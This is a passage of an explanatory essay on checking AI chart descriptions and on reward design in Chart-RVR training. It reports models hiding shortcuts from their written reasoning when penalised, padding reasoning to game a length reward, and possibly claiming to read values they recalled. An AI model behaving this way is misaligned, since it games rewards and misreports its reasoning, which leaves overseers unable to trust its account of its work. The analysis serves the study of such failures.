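- The code ran but tested the wrong thing. To verify that points formed a cluster in some region, for example, one program checked only whether the region contained at least one point. Faulty logic of this kind caused 20.3% of all mistakes across the four methods, although only two of them used code.
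- Splitting the description into claims lost a detail. "Significantly increase" became "increases", so the check missed that the increase was small.
- The AI judge misunderstood the chart.
- The extracted table was wrong, so correct code gave a wrong verdict.

The last cause also limits a reviewer who recomputes an answer from a model's table. If the checking model also reads Germany as 80 million, its code will mark as correct both the false statement that Germany has 80 million people and the true statement that the difference is 25 million. The reviewer can avoid faulty code by writing the formula personally, but has to check the table against the chart to find errors in it.

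The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge descriptions of 896 complex charts, mostly from computer science papers. It found no fault with 95% of the claims by GPT-5.4, 87% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 73% of those by Llama 4 Scout. The 16 test descriptions had about 59 points each, and at that length a 5% error rate means around three false statements per description. When a chart had no printed values, the models often misread bar heights and line positions, which led to wrong claims about trends and extremes.

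The AI judge's ranking of descriptions agreed fairly well with that of human experts, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.86 between experts. This makes an AI judge useful for comparing models or choosing which descriptions to read first. But this one missed 12% of the errors in the test, so important numbers still need a human check.

### Training that changes only the text

A serious objection to training a model on its written reasoning is that the training may improve how the reasoning looks without improving the model's behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

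Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 = 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

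The model could reduce that penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and the second was probably easier. In Chart-RVR, a model can't raise its table reward just by changing its tone or phrasing. If the reference table has Germany at 84 million, the model gets credit for that cell only by writing 84. The rewards for the chart type and the answer work the same way.

The other rewards, most obviously those for format and length, are closer to Google's penalty because they depend on how the response looks. Early in training, some models padded their reasoning with blank lines or repeated the same step until it was long enough for the length reward. Sinha and colleagues fixed this by giving half the reward for 100 tokens and none for text with long runs of blank lines.

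The reward for the steps measures their resemblance to a reference text, though it looks like a reward for good reasoning. Like CRYSTAL's matching, it barely penalizes a wrong number. If the cosine similarity between a sentence with 80 million and the reference with 84 million is 0.98, the false sentence scores 0.99 out of 1. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two kinds of reward, and rely on the answer, type and table rewards for correctness.

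Counting the bonus for a readable table, slightly less than half of the maximum reward depends on facts about the chart. This share understates how much those facts influence training, because training responds only to differences in reward among the four responses. The model learned the format very early, and after that nearly every response earned the format points.

The steps reward, which is about wording, improved how the reasoning looked to a judge much more than it improved accuracy on new charts. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, adding the type and table rewards to the answer reward raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, and adding the steps reward raised it by another 1 to 3. But the steps reward raised GPT-4o's rating for checkable steps from 3.58 to 4.36, a larger gain than the one from imitation training to training with the type and table rewards (3.12 to 3.58). On ChartFC, however,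 the steps reward raised accuracy by almost 14 points.

The steps reward could even teach a model to hide that it is answering from memory. If a model writes "I recall that Germany has 84 million people", its step is less similar to a reference step about reading the bar than if it recalls the same number and claims to have read it, so the false claim would get a higher reward. Sinha and colleagues didn't test for this. Their training also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting too far from how it wrote before training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with such a penalty learned to exploit flaws in their tasks while their reasoning described solving them properly. Those tasks weren't about charts, so the finding is only a reason to check whether chart models do the same.

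The table reward also has gaps. On a chart of real populations, a model can fill in 84 and 59 from memory and get the same reward as if it had read the bars. Charts with invented data would close that gap. Chart-RVR also rewards the table and the answer separately, and no part of the total depends on whether the answer follows from the table. A model that writes a perfect table and then recalls "25 million" therefore gets the same reward as one that calculates it from the table.

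Editing the table can show whether the model uses it. A researcher could stop the model after it writes the table, change Germany from 84 to 94, and let it continue. An answer of 35 would show that the table affects the answer, while 25 would suggest that the number came from somewhere else, possibly a second reading of the chart. Sinha and colleagues leave for future work a similar experiment, in which someone corrects a mistake in the model's output.
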